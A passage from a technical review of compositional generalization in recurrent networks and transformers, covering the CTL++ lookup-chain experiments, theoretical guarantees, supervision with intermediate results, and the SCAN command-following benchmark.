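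Variant S, for "staged", has two paths, a and b, each with a group of first-stage functions and a group of second-stage functions. Functions come in pairs, with a first-stage function followed by a second-stage function. In training, both functions in a pair come from the same path, although a longer chain can change paths after each pair. In the test, the second function comes from the other path. A fifth group contains second-stage functions that follow first-stage functions from both paths in training. Variant S has no single-function examples.

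In the table, p and q belong to one group and r and s to the other. In variant S, p and q are the first and second stages of path a, r and s are the same stages of path b, and o is a shared function.

| Variant | Training chains | Test chains |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 p r; 3 s q r | 3 p q; 3 r s r |
| R | 3 p q; 3 r s r | 3 p r; 3 s q r |
| S | 3 p q; 3 r s; 3 p o; 3 r o; 3 p q r s | 3 p s; 3 r q |

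### Scores on variants A and R

Csordás and colleagues tested a bidirectional LSTM, a transformer that applies one layer repeatedly, and the Neural Data Router, their modified transformer that had scored perfectly on longer chains. The scores are averages over 25 training runs, and random guessing would score 0.125.

| Network | A, familiar patterns | A, new patterns | R, familiar patterns | R, new patterns |
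|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Transformer | 1.00 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Neural Data Router | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The Neural Data Router shows that a model can have one of the two abilities without the other. It handled chains twice as long as its training chains but often failed on new patterns of familiar length. It averaged 0.75 on variant R, but results varied widely between runs. Only 32% of the runs scored above 95%, and none did on variant A. The transformer passed 95% on variant R in 20% of runs, but this overstates its success, because half of the 50 transformers never learned the training task in the time allowed and were left out of the averages.

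The LSTM was the only network that succeeded consistently, although it was the smallest, with about 408,000 adjustable weights compared with more than 670,000 for each of the others. Its accuracy of 0.95 on variant A may reflect rare mistakes. A chain of six functions has five places where one function follows another, and a 1% error rate at each would reduce accuracy to about 95%.

This is much better than the unguided networks of Hupkes and colleagues did on withheld pairs of tables, and the LSTM had no attention targets or intermediate results either. However, it had far more training data, and every function appeared in chains during training, so it never had to use one that it had seen only as an atomic task. All the runs used the same 32 functions and the same groups, so the spread between runs does not show how much the scores depend on that choice.

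Csordás and colleagues did not test an LSTM that reads in only one direction. Judging by the original task, the input would probably be much harder for such a network as written than in reverse.

Recurrent networks do not always outperform transformers on new combinations. In *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers* (2023), transformers trained on 30 to 100 compositions of five functions handled 3,125 unseen ones almost perfectly, while LSTMs failed in the same set-up. Unlike in CTL++, the networks had to write out the result of every step. They also trained on far fewer compositions than in CTL++, whose 300,000 examples must contain at least tens of thousands of different ones. Either difference could explain why the ranking reversed.

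### Two representations of one symbol

The task has only eight symbols and 32 functions, so Csordás and colleagues could inspect every case. Since each function is one-to-one, exactly one input makes it return the symbol 6. For each function, they gave the network that input and recorded the vector just below the output layer. They compared these vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

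In successful runs of the Neural Data Router on variant R, every function produced much the same vector for a given symbol. In a typical failed run, the vectors for 6 formed two clusters, one for each group of functions. The output layer had learned to map both clusters to 6. But during training the network had never applied one group's functions to the other group's vectors for 6, so it had not been trained to handle them correctly.

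A two-function example shows how this can happen without any training errors. Suppose p turns 3 into 6 and 6 into 2, while r turns 5 into 6 and 6 into 1. The network represents 6 as (1, 1) when it is the original input, (1, 0) when p has produced it and (0, 1) when r has. To recognise 6 as an input, p checks only the first number and r only the second. The output layer accepts a 1 in either place as 6.

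| Chain | In training? | Version of 6 before the last function | Number checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 p | yes | (1, 1) | first: 1 | 2, correct |
| 6 r | yes | (1, 1) | second: 1 | 1, correct |
| 3 p p | yes | (1, 0) | first: 1 | 2, correct |
| 5 r r | yes | (0, 1) | second: 1 | 1, correct |
| 3 p r | no | (1, 0) | second: 0 | no sign of 6 |
| 5 r p | no | (0, 1) | first: 0 | no sign of 6 |

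The network has learned both functions and can chain each with itself. It fails to chain one with the other only because the first function's output is in a form the second cannot use.

The split was sometimes only partial. For the symbol 3 in the same failed run, some functions in the first group produced the same vector as the second group, forming a large cluster, and the rest formed a small one. Csordás and colleagues tested the effect of this by applying two functions in a row. Vectors from the small cluster worked only with functions from the first group, whereas vectors from the large cluster worked with both groups. This is stronger evidence than the similarity measurements alone because it connects the clusters to right and wrong answers.

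Small mismatches may also explain why variant A was harder than variant R. Csordás and colleagues suggest that these mismatches add up when every function in a chain comes from the same group, but they did not test this. The number of new pairings cannot explain the difference, because every pair of neighbouring functions in a test chain is new in both variants.

The published analysis covers only the Neural Data Router, so it is less clear why the LSTM did better. One possible advantage is that the LSTM reuses the same weights at every step. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) found that a transformer with repeated layers could reuse a rule from the first step of a problem to complete the second. But both transformers in CTL++ also repeat a single layer, so reusing weights does not guarantee success.

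The merging process that van Rossem and Saxe found in simple recurrent networks suggests a further reason. In variant R, the network is in one hidden state after reading 6 and in another after applying p to 3. Both states must lead to the same answers whenever more functions from p's group follow, so training should move them closer together. For the same reason, the results of r should move towards the state for reading 6. If both mergers happen, the results of p and r end up with the same representation, although p and r never appear in the same chain. No one has checked whether this happens in the LSTM.

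### How much overlap the networks needed

Variant S removes that link through the original symbol. An input symbol always goes to a first-stage function, and the result always goes to a second-stage function. The network can learn that a 6 on path a is the same as a 6 on path b only from the shared functions.

Csordás and colleagues varied this evidence by changing the number of shared functions and by limiting which symbols each shared function could receive after each path. For example, if o receives symbols 0 to 5 on path a and 2 to 7 on path b, the two paths have four symbols in common for o. Across all the shared functions, the symbols in common always included all eight.

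The Neural Data Router reached 100% only when 16 of the 32 functions were shared and the paths had at least six of the eight symbols in common for each shared function. The bidirectional LSTM and the transformer also scored lower with less overlap. With 16 shared functions, the LSTM did significantly worse than the Neural Data Router, and the transformer did better, so the LSTM's advantage on variants A and R did not carry over. Small differences mean little with only five runs for each amount of overlap, but the models clearly needed a large overlap. Csordás and colleagues consider such a large overlap unrealistic for practical problems, where functions may be more complex and take several inputs.

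#### What the training data determine

Without shared functions, the training data cannot determine the test answers. Suppose every first-stage function on path a swaps 6 and 2 in its results, and every second-stage function on path a swaps them back before computing its own result. All the training answers stay the same. But if p now returns 2 instead of 6, a second-stage function from path b will receive the wrong symbol.

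There are 8! = 40,320 ways to relabel the results on path a like this, and they all fit the training data equally well. A network that learns the right one does so because of some built-in bias or by luck.

If a learner had exactly eight internal symbols, one shared function, o, would be enough to identify the right answer, provided o received all eight symbols from both paths. Because o gives a different answer for each symbol, the learner would have to represent a 6 from path a and a 6 from path b the same way. A neural network can hold more than eight representations, so it can keep separate versions of each symbol for the two paths and learn how o should treat both. The evidence therefore identifies the right answer for a learner that uses as few symbols as possible, but the training loss does not require the network to do so.

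Chang and colleagues formalise this kind of evidence. They define the coverage of a data set as the training inputs plus every input that can be reached from them by swapping parts that have given the same results in at least k shared contexts. In variants A and R, the result of p can be swapped for the equivalent original symbol, which turns a withheld chain into a trained one. In variant S, the swap has to rely on contexts that contain shared functions. Coverage depends only on the data, so the experimenter can calculate it before training a network.

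In their two-step task with 50 possible symbols, 5,000 training examples covered every combination of familiar steps at k = 1, but transformers needed around 20,000 to get all of them right. Accuracy on items outside coverage stayed at chance throughout training. The networks were transformers and one state-space model, not LSTMs, but the gap between 5,000 and 20,000 examples resembles the one in variant S, where a single shared function could suffice but the Neural Data Router needed 16.

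Sometimes the data favor representing the same intermediate result in several ways. In another task, Chang and colleagues let one input affect both the intermediate result and the second step directly, so two inputs with the same intermediate result could require different answers. After very long training on nearly all the familiar combinations, the model reached 96% accuracy but still represented the intermediate result differently for each value of that input. High accuracy therefore does not guarantee a single representation, even when the task has a single intermediate result.

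### One linking fact

Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, studies a simpler kind of model and works out when its training facts determine a combination. Each object has a position, given by 16 numbers, and each relation has one displacement, used wherever the relation occurs. If object A stands in relation u to object B, training moves A's position plus u's displacement closer to B's position. Following two relations in a row means adding their displacements.

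Suppose a third relation w always leads to the same object as u followed by v. The model is not told this and has to recover the law w = u + v from facts such as these:

A + u = B

B + v = C

A + w = C

Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives u + v − w = 0, so the law follows. But if the only fact about w is D + w = E, and nothing else fixes the position of E, w can take any value and E will shift to match. The model can then fit every fact perfectly and still have the wrong displacement for w.

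Rydel proves that this holds generally in such worlds. The facts determine a law if and only if one can build the law by adding and subtracting multiples of the training equations. In matrix form, if the vector ℓ contains the coefficients of the law and the columns of Q₊ are the directions that the facts constrain, the condition is

ℓ = Q₊Q₊ᵀℓ

A part of ℓ that disappears in this projection is a direction in which the displacements can change without affecting the training loss.

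To test the theory, Rydel built worlds in which the model knew u, v and w but no observed w fact joined the ends of a two-step path. After the model had learned these facts, one copy continued with the same facts and another received one additional w fact that closed such a path. The additional fact then appeared once in every pass through the training data. These are the scores on withheld combinations after 2,000 passes, averaged over 200 worlds:

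| Depth of the model | Without the linking fact | With the linking fact | Median passes to reach 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 77.4% | 1,850 |
| 2 | 3.2% | 100% | 160 |
| 3 | 2.6% | 100% | 60 |

More training on the old facts was not enough, as the control group's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Every linked world eventually passed 90%, so the lower score at depth 1 reflects slow learning rather than missing evidence.

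The "spectral" part of the theory predicts how long this takes. In the shallow model, the error in a law that the facts determine is a sum of terms, each of which shrinks according to

e^(−λt/τ)

where t is the number of passes and τ sets the time scale. The number λ measures how strongly the training facts constrain that part of the error. A law that depends on weakly constrained parts takes longer to learn, even if the facts determine it completely. In one experiment with 16 such laws, the median time to learn a law ranged from 4,000 to 21,438 passes at depth 1, and from 1,125 to 1,400 at depth 3.

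A model can therefore score low on new combinations because it is slow to learn an answer that the facts determine, in which case more training helps. It can also score low because the facts don't determine the answer, and then only new evidence or a suitable built-in preference helps.

Another of Rydel's experiments is closer to variant S. The model learned two grids of objects that used the same relations, but nothing fixed the position of one grid relative to the other. On average, it correctly answered at most one of 80 comparisons between the grids before a single fact linked them. Thirty thousand passes after the link was added, the averages were 77.8, 79.9 and 80.0 for the three depths. The link aligned the grids much as a shared function can align the symbols of two paths. In most worlds, it also made the model temporarily get at least one previously learned fact wrong.

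These results do not directly extend to recurrent networks. Rydel's models are shallow or deep linear networks, with no activation functions and no hidden state updated from one input to the next. The order in which displacements are added does not affect the total, but the order in which g and c are applied usually affects the result. The model also gives each object a single position, so it cannot develop the two versions of a symbol that caused failures in CTL++. This may be why one fact had such a large effect.

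### When success is certain

*A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* covers a much wider range of networks. It treats a network as a set of components, each of which always gives the same output for the same input. It assumes that every step needed in the test has appeared in training, though the combination is new. Under this assumption, a network that meets three conditions is certain to generalise from correct training answers.

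The network's components must be connected in the same way as the steps of the task. Each internal value must never stand for two different intermediate results, and the network must use no more values than there are intermediate results. If we take the eight symbols as the intermediate results, the Neural Data Router violates this last condition because it has two versions of 6.

The paper illustrates this with exclusive-or, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they are equal. The task is to combine x₁ and x₂, then combine the result with x₃:

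| x₁, x₂, x₃ | Result of x₁ and x₂ | Final answer | Used for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | training |
| 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | training |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | training |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | training |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | training |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | training |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | test |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | test |

One test input is 1, 0, 0. In training, the inputs 1, 0 were always followed by 1, but the inputs 0, 1, which have the same intermediate result, were also followed by 0. If the network represents both pairs by the same value, its second component has already learned the right answer. If it represents them by different values, the second component receives an unfamiliar input, much as r does when it receives p's version of 6.

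To encourage the network to merge such values, the training added noise to them and penalised large ones. With the two-part structure and this pressure to merge, the network was correct on both test inputs in all 25 runs. An ordinary fully connected network got both wrong every time. Removing the two-part structure, the pressure to merge, or the last two training rows also reduced accuracy to zero. Without those two rows, the final answer always equals x₂, so a simple rule that ignores the other inputs fits the training data.

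The theorem applies to recurrent networks because its definition of a component includes one that the network reuses at every step. When a lookup chain starts with the symbol, a recurrent network already has a suitable structure, because it combines its current state with the next function just as the task combines the current symbol with that function. The network still has to learn a representation that is unambiguous and free of unnecessary distinctions. When the functions come first, the network's steps no longer match the steps of this solution.

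The result does not show that gradient descent will find such a representation. In the exclusive-or example, the experimenter supplied the structure and an extra training penalty. Hidden states can merge in ordinary recurrent networks, which suggests that the penalty may sometimes be unnecessary, but van Rossem and Saxe also found networks that never merged enough states to generalise.

The three conditions are shown to be necessary only under the assumption that a guarantee requires every component to have received all its test inputs during training, or some equivalent condition. The proof then compares the network with its own internal computation, so the two match automatically. A network without a guarantee can still answer every test item correctly. Extra representations are also harmless if each function has learned to handle all of them, as happened with the larger cluster for the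 symbol 3.

#### A guarantee for small recurrent networks

Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, prove a result specifically about simple recurrent networks. The network follows the rules

h_t = σ(Λh_{t−1} + Bx_t) and y_t = σ(Ah_t)

where σ is the sigmoid function and y_t is the output after each input. The matrices A, B and Λ must be square and invertible, which means that the input, hidden state and output all have the same size. The correct answers must also come from some network of this form.

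If a trained network gives exactly the right outputs for a sufficiently varied set of one- and two-item sequences, the first output determines A and B, except for the order of the hidden units, and the second output determines Λ. The trained network must therefore be the same as the one that generated the answers. It cannot have a second representation of the same information, and it will also be correct on new combinations and longer sequences.

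Ahuja and Mansouri trained recurrent networks on sequences of ten random vectors whose entries had a sum close to its expected value, then tested them on sequences with more extreme sums. The average squared error was less than one millionth. These networks had a larger output stage than the theorem allows, so this kind of generalization can extend somewhat beyond the cases the theorem covers.

The guarantee does not hold for recurrent networks of unlimited size, which can match the right function on all the training sequences and still be wrong on everything else. Ahuja and Mansouri point out that gradient descent will not necessarily find this bad solution. Their theorem also does not cover the bidirectional LSTM in CTL++, because it has gates and 128 hidden units in each direction for only eight possible answers. A network of that size could have fitted the same training data without being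 able to combine the two groups, so the LSTM's high scores on variants A and R must come from the kind of solution that training tends to find.

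## Writing out intermediate results as a form of supervision

Requiring the network to write out the result of every step can influence which solution training finds. This provides less information about the solution than hidden-state targets do, because it doesn't specify how the network should encode the results.

In the earlier example, table g turns 001 into 110 and table c turns 110 into 111. If only the final answer counts, the loss for the chain "001 g c" is

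L = −log p(111 | 001 g c)

If the network also has to write the intermediate result, the loss has two terms:

L = −log p(110 | 001 g c) − log p(111 | 001 g c, 110)

For the second term, the program supplies the correct 110 during training even if the network wrote something else, a practice called teacher forcing. The network can therefore learn c while it is still making mistakes with g. Without the first term, it gets feedback about g only through its own computation of c, which is close to random early in training. In testing, the network has to rely on what it wrote.

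### A parity task with eight bits

In *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022) proved that intermediate results can make a task learnable for a simple recurrent network when gradient descent on final answers alone would fail. Their main example is bit-subset parity. The network reads d random bits and has to output whether the number of ones in a certain half of the positions is odd or even. These positions stay the same throughout training, but the network isn't given them.

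Suppose there are eight bits and the relevant positions are 2, 3, 5 and 8. For the input 10111101, those positions contain 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the answer is "odd". Wies and colleagues split the problem into parities of two items at a time. After reading the eight bits, the network gives three answers:

| Answer | What it depends on | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| First intermediate result | bits 2 and 3 (0 and 1) | odd |
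| Second intermediate result | bits 5 and 8 (1 and 1) | even |
| Final answer | the two results above | odd |

The final step follows a simple rule: the answer is "even" if the two intermediate results are the same and "odd" if they differ.

Without the intermediate results, the network has to find the right four positions out of 70 possible sets, and a nearly correct set is no better than a completely wrong one. A network that used positions 2, 3, 5 and 7 would be right only when bits 7 and 8 were equal, which is half the time. Gradient descent therefore gets almost no signal that the network is getting closer to the right set.

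The wrong pair of positions also predicts an intermediate result correctly only half the time, but there are just 28 pairs to choose from. With 32 bits, there are 496 pairs, compared with about 601 million sets of 16 positions.

The task is hard to learn even though a recurrent network could represent a solution to the eight-bit version with at most 16 states, by keeping track of its place in the input and the parity so far.

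### What the theorem guarantees

Wies and colleagues analyse a simple recurrent network with m hidden units:

h_t = ReLU(W h_{t−1} + A e_{z_t}) and f_t = Bᵀh_t

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, e_{z_t} is the code for the current bit, and the sign of f_t gives the answer. Training changes only W, so the other weights and the initial hidden state keep their random starting values.

The positive result requires each answer to depend on a few earlier items through a low-degree polynomial of their weighted sum. The number of items and the degree must stay fixed as the input grows. Two-bit parity meets this condition. If s is the sum of the two bits, then 2s² − 4s + 1 equals 1 when s is 0 or 2 and −1 when s is 1.

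Under these conditions, a wide enough network learns the whole task to any desired accuracy, with high probability over its random starting weights and the random training examples. The number of updates grows only polynomially with the number of bits.

The proof also has to account for the network using correct intermediate results in training but its own in testing. The probability of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates at each step, measured when the earlier results are correct. With three steps and a 1% error rate at each, the final answer is wrong at most 3% of the time. With 128 bits there are 63 steps, so each step must be much more accurate to give a useful guarantee.

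Wies and colleagues use earlier results to show that when a network is trained on final answers alone, its accuracy stays close to chance unless the number of updates grows exponentially with the number of bits. This holds for most choices of the hidden positions and for any neural network whose gradients are not extremely large. Accuracy stays low because the gradient is nearly the same whichever positions are correct. The result covers full gradient descent, which averages over all inputs and computes each gradient to limited precision, but not stochastic gradient descent, which uses a few examples at a time and can learn parities efficiently from specially constructed starting weights.

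Wies and colleagues then extend the positive result to every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time. Any such function breaks down into logic gates with only a few inputs each, and the network can be trained on the output of every gate. Under standard assumptions in cryptography, some of these functions cannot be learned efficiently from final answers alone by any algorithm.

This is a strong result, but the polynomial bound is too large to be practical. By the formula in the paper's appendix, the complexity of learning two-bit parities grows as T²⁴, where T is the sequence length, and the number of updates needed for the guarantee grows as the square of that. For the ten-symbol sequences in the eight-bit example, this is 10⁴⁸ updates, ignoring constants. The experimenter also has to know the hidden positions to write the intermediate results, so the training data already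 contain much of the solution.

The experiments that accompany the theorem used only transformers. Wies and colleagues counted how many updates a 12-layer model needed to exceed 60% accuracy, after which it soon became almost perfect:

| Bits | With intermediate results | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 79 | 185 |
| 16 | 333 | about 212,000 |
| 32 | 1,480 | no success after 2 million |
| 128 | about 58,000 | no success after 100,000 |

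With eight bits, the transformer learned the task either way.

### Why the lookup networks still memorised

Liška and colleagues required their 50,000 networks to write intermediate results, but the average score on withheld inputs was only 19.60%. They report in a footnote, without giving figures, that the results were stable when the networks wrote only the final output. These results seem at first to conflict with the theorem.

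One reason it doesn't is that the chains were so short. A chain of two tables has a single intermediate result, and in the parity task the advantage of intermediate results was small at eight bits and grew with the size of the problem. The theorem also addresses a different difficulty. In subset parity, a network trained by full gradient descent on final answers alone stays close to chance unless it is given exponentially many updates. Most of Liška and colleagues' networks, by contrast, mastered their training items, but what they learned didn't carry over to the withheld ones.

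Writing the intermediate result also does not rule out memorisation. When the network writes the second result for «gc:001», its hidden state can still contain the code «gc» and the original string 001, which are enough to look up a memorised answer. Composing and memorising both give the correct output on every training item. With a million episodes and only 448 different items in the second phase, each item came up more than 2,000 times on average, so the network had many chances to memorise them.

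Random inputs make this kind of shortcut much harder in the parity task. With 32 bits there are over four billion possible inputs, and only the two relevant bits reliably predict an intermediate result. The theorem also assumes that test inputs are drawn in the same way as training inputs. It does not require the network to reuse what it learned at one step in another, or to handle a new combination of steps.

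The lookup networks lacked a reliable way to choose which stored function to apply next. The results for attentive guidance support this explanation. Hupkes and colleagues' guided and unguided models both wrote out every intermediate result, but only the guided ones learned which symbol to use at each step, and only they composed reliably.

### When a recurrent network should write its results

For sums of up to ten numbers, Ebrahimi and colleagues found that an LSTM's success depends heavily on when it writes its partial results. They also tested sums of up to 30 numbers, where the LSTM gave the remainder after division by 2, 3 or 5. Division by 2 is parity, but here every bit counts, so the network does not have to discover which positions matter. The table shows how many training examples the LSTM needed:

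| What the LSTM writes | Remainder by 2 | Remainder by 3 | Remainder by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final result only | 54 | 526 | not learned |
| All partial results, after reading everything | 37,100 | 5.2 million | 2.1 million |
| Each partial result as soon as a number arrives | 2 | 8 | 47 |

Ebrahimi and colleagues counted a training set as large enough if at least one of 15 runs succeeded, so a typical run may need more examples. Learning parity from two examples is also less surprising than it looks, because two sequences can contain up to 60 labelled steps.

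The LSTM easily learned parity from final answers alone. This does not contradict the negative result of Wies and colleagues, which concerns a large family of parity functions, one for each set of hidden positions. No network can be well suited in advance to all of them, but a recurrent network is well suited to the one that counts every bit, because it can repeat the same simple update at each step.

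Writing the partial results after reading the whole input, as in Wies and colleagues' format, made parity much harder for the LSTM. For remainders after division by 5, however, it made learning possible where training on final answers alone had failed, which is the kind of benefit the theorem describes. Even then, the LSTM did not learn a procedure that worked on sequences twice as long.

Transformers show the opposite pattern. For sequences of up to 20 numbers and division by 5, a transformer needed 1,700 examples when it wrote the partial results after all the numbers and 2 million when it wrote them as the numbers arrived. The LSTM needed 68,100 examples in the first case and 80 in the second. Results about intermediate outputs in transformers are therefore a poor guide to recurrent networks unless we account for when the outputs are written.

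The format that helped Ebrahimi and colleagues' LSTMs most is still untested on lookup tables. In the lookup task with the string first, the network would write the current string after reading each table name. The lookup networks of Liška, Hupkes and Dubois and their colleagues instead answered only after reading the whole input, and the LSTM of Csordás and colleagues wrote only the final result.

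A recurrent network may also need only some of the intermediate results. Siems and colleagues trained a linear recurrent network on the rearrangement task written as code, using training data that included the current arrangement after every one, two, four or eight commands. In all five training runs, the network learned the task and worked on longer sequences. The network was a variant of the DeltaNet design, so an LSTM or GRU might behave differently.

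In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) explain why recurrence suits such tasks. They construct a recurrent network that combines operations one at a time and needs no more hidden units for long sequences than for short ones. They also report partial evidence that gradient descent can find such solutions. Unlike standard recurrent networks, theirs squares its activations.

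### Composing bijections with and without the steps

*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, by Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues, directly compares the two output formats on a task close to table lookup. The input is a string of six symbols from an alphabet of ten. Most of the functions are bijections, which replace each symbol according to a one-to-one table. A chain has five places, each of which either applies one of four functions or leaves the string unchanged, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains.

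A transformer that wrote out every step could solve new chains after training on about 100 of these chains. Transformers that gave only final answers failed on new chains even after training on 2,000. They also failed on chains of just two bijections, even when training covered 500 of the 625 possible pairs.

Ramesh and colleagues explain this by the order of a transformer's layers. To answer in one pass, the model must apply the first function in an earlier layer than the second. If it has learned F in an early layer and G in a later one, it can apply F and then G, but applying G and then F would require another copy of F after G. Writing out the first function's result lets the model start again from the first layer and reuse the same copy of each function. A recurrent network already reuses its weights at each step, so this particular argument for intermediate outputs does not apply to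 it.

Transformers learned to compose two functions from final answers alone when one function replaced the symbols in a string and the other changed their order. After training on 250 of the 625 such pairs, the model could handle all of them. Ramesh and colleagues suspect this was easier because the two functions act on different properties of the string.

The LSTMs did badly both with and without intermediate steps written out. Ramesh and colleagues trained LSTMs of 12 sizes on 50 chains of five bijections, with every step written out. Seven scored above 99% on the trained chains, but the best score on new chains was 28.8%, compared with 10% for guessing. With final answers only, LSTMs trained on 250 pairs of a replacement and a reordering scored between 22.5% and 69.1%. The two sets of scores come from different tasks, so they do not show which format is better for an LSTM.

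As in the early lookup experiments, the networks trained on five-step chains fitted the training data and wrote the intermediate results but could not handle new combinations. Ramesh and colleagues attribute the transformers' advantage to attention. They found that a one-layer transformer attended to the name of the next function and to the symbol it had to change. The unguided lookup networks also had attention but failed to learn this selection, so having attention does not guarantee that a network will learn it.

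### Mixing easy and hard problems

An experimenter can also provide the intermediate steps as separate, easier problems. The answer to "001 g" is the intermediate result of "001 g c", so a training set with both problems gives the network the same information without requiring it to write two results in one answer.

In *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025) proved how much writing out intermediate results can help a transformer. Their task alternates between hidden one-to-one tables, which the model has to learn, and tables given in the input. With two of each, the model applies the first hidden table to a starting item, applies the first given table to the result, and then does the same with the second hidden table and the second given table. In general there are k hidden tables, and every table has N entries.

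If the training data contain only chains of the full length k, methods that learn only from averages over the data need either a number of examples or an amount of computation that grows exponentially with k. Researchers often model gradient descent as a method of this kind. In principle, roughly kN log N examples contain enough information to identify the hidden tables. The difficulty is the same as in subset parity, where a partly correct solution does no better than chance.

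Adding shorter chains to the training data removes this obstacle. Wang and colleagues first trained a transformer on chains of length one, then two, then four, and so on up to k. Each new layer learned to combine two results from the layer below, and the number of examples grew only polynomially. Mixing all these lengths from the start also worked. The layers still learn in order in that case, because a layer has nothing useful to learn from until the layers below it have learned their steps.

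In the proof, some of the transformer's weights are set by hand, and each layer is trained with a single large update. In an experiment closer to ordinary practice, a standard transformer could not learn chains of length four from 100,000 examples of that length, but it succeeded when the examples mixed lengths one, two and four.

These results concern only transformers and may not carry over to recurrent networks. Wang and colleagues cite a proof that, on a related task, a recurrent network needs either at least k layers or a width that grows with N. A recurrent network can still solve the lookup task when the string comes first, as the LSTM of Csordás and colleagues did without writing any intermediate results. Its training data also mixed easy and hard problems, with chains of one to five tables, but no one has trained the same LSTM on chains of length five alone.

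Training on shorter problems doesn't always help recurrent networks. Ebrahimi and colleagues also built training sets from the shortest sequences, adding longer ones only when those ran out. For parity with up to 30 bits, the LSTM then needed 16 examples instead of 54. For remainders after division by 5 with up to ten numbers, it needed 22,700 examples instead of 707. A set of that size already includes sequences of seven numbers, so the shorter ones evidently didn't teach the network the general rule.

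Liška and colleagues' networks apparently treated «gc» as an undivided name, and they even succeeded more often without the easy atomic tasks. An easy problem helps with a harder one only if the network represents the part they share in the same way in both.

### Continuing beyond the supervised steps

A network that has learned each step accurately may still go wrong when it has to continue for more steps than in training. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) studied this in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, using attention models rather than recurrent ones. The models had to estimate the weights of a linear formula from noisy examples. They were trained on a few successive improvements to an estimate and then had to keep improving a new estimate by themselves.

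With enough training steps in total, the models learned the correct update and could repeat it beyond the length they had seen. With too few, the outcome also depended on how many examples each problem contained. The error sometimes stayed bounded. In other cases, each step added a new error and the squared error grew quadratically with the number of steps, or the updates magnified existing errors and it grew exponentially. When each problem contained few examples, adding training steps at first increased the error on long runs.

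Small errors matter less with lookup tables, because the network writes a definite string at each step, which discards any slight inaccuracy in its internal state. But if it writes the wrong string, the final answer will be wrong even if it applies the remaining tables correctly, since one-to-one tables never turn two different strings into the same one. If errors are independent, a network that is right 99% of the time at each step would complete a chain of ten tables correctly only about 90% of the time.

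## Standard recurrent networks on command-following tasks

Lookup tables have no grammar. Every table name has the same kind of role, and in the simplest format the names appear in the order the network has to use them. The navigation commands in Lake and Baroni's SCAN benchmark are closer to language, because their words have different roles and a network has to work out which words belong together before it can produce the right actions.

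### Commands and actions

The input is a command in simplified English and the output is a sequence of actions:

| Command | Actions |
|---|---|
| jump twice | JUMP JUMP |
| jump left | LTURN JUMP |
| jump opposite left | LTURN LTURN JUMP |
| jump around right | RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP RTURN JUMP |
| walk thrice after jump left | LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK |

"Twice" and "thrice" repeat the phrase before them. "After" reverses the order of the two phrases it joins, so the network has to start its answer with the second phrase.

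The four verbs (jump, walk, run and look), the word "turn" and the direction words combine to make 34 phrases. Each can stand alone or be followed by "twice" or "thrice", which gives 102 commands. Joining any two of these with "and" or "after" gives another 2 × 102² = 20,808, so SCAN has 20,910 commands in total, nearly all of which join two shorter commands.

Lake and Baroni tested simple recurrent networks, LSTMs and GRUs as encoder-decoders, with and without attention. They also varied network size and dropout, for 180 designs in total, and trained each design five times per experiment. An LSTM with two layers of 200 units and no attention did best overall. The table gives the average accuracy of this LSTM and of the best design for each split.

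| Split | Training commands | Test commands | Best overall LSTM | Best design for the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | a random 80% | the other 20% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| Length | 16,990 that need up to 22 actions | 3,920 that need 24 to 48 | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" | "turn left" by itself, and every command without it | 1,208 that combine it with other words | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| "Jump" | "jump" by itself, and every command without it | 7,706 that combine it with other words | 0.08% | 1.2% |

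In the last two splits, the isolated command made up about a tenth of the training examples, so the networks were trained on it many times.

The random split is easier than its small training sets suggest. The LSTM still scored about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands, and 54% after training on 2%. But even 2% is more than 400 commands, enough for each of the 102 simple phrases to occur about eight times. A network could pass the test by storing those phrases whole and learning two ways of joining them. Vegner and colleagues suspect that this split tests only the weak end of Hadley's scale. The two halves of a command also don't interact. The actions for "walk left" are the same whatever comes before "and", whereas the second table in a lookup chain needs the result of the first.

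Gates mattered more than attention here. Simple recurrent networks averaged 59.7% with attention, but without it the best one scored below 1.5% and did equally badly on its training data.

On the length split, some networks failed partly because they stopped too early, as in the lookup experiments of Dubois and colleagues. When Lake and Baroni made the decoder continue to the correct length, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2% for the best design, a small GRU with attention, but only from 13.8% to 23.6% for the LSTM. Stopping too early was not the GRU's only problem, since even with this help its accuracy fell from 96% on commands that need 24 actions to 23% on those that need 48.

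### Why "turn left" worked and "jump" did not

The two splits have the same design, but in the training data the action LTURN occurs in the answers to many other commands, such as "walk left", while JUMP occurs only as the answer to "jump". The network therefore learns how to use LTURN in longer sequences.

Patel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2022) tested this difference with a transformer in *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models*. They changed the meaning of "jump" to WALK throughout the training and test data. In training, "jump" still appeared only by itself, but its action was now familiar, and the transformer became almost perfect. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from the unfamiliar output.

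The encoder's representation of "jump" was also a problem. Lake and Baroni used cosine similarity to compare the encoder's hidden states after different commands. "Run" was close to "look" (0.73) and "walk" (0.65), but the closest training command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. Because the encoder did not represent "jump" as the same kind of word as the other verbs, the network did not process it in the same way.

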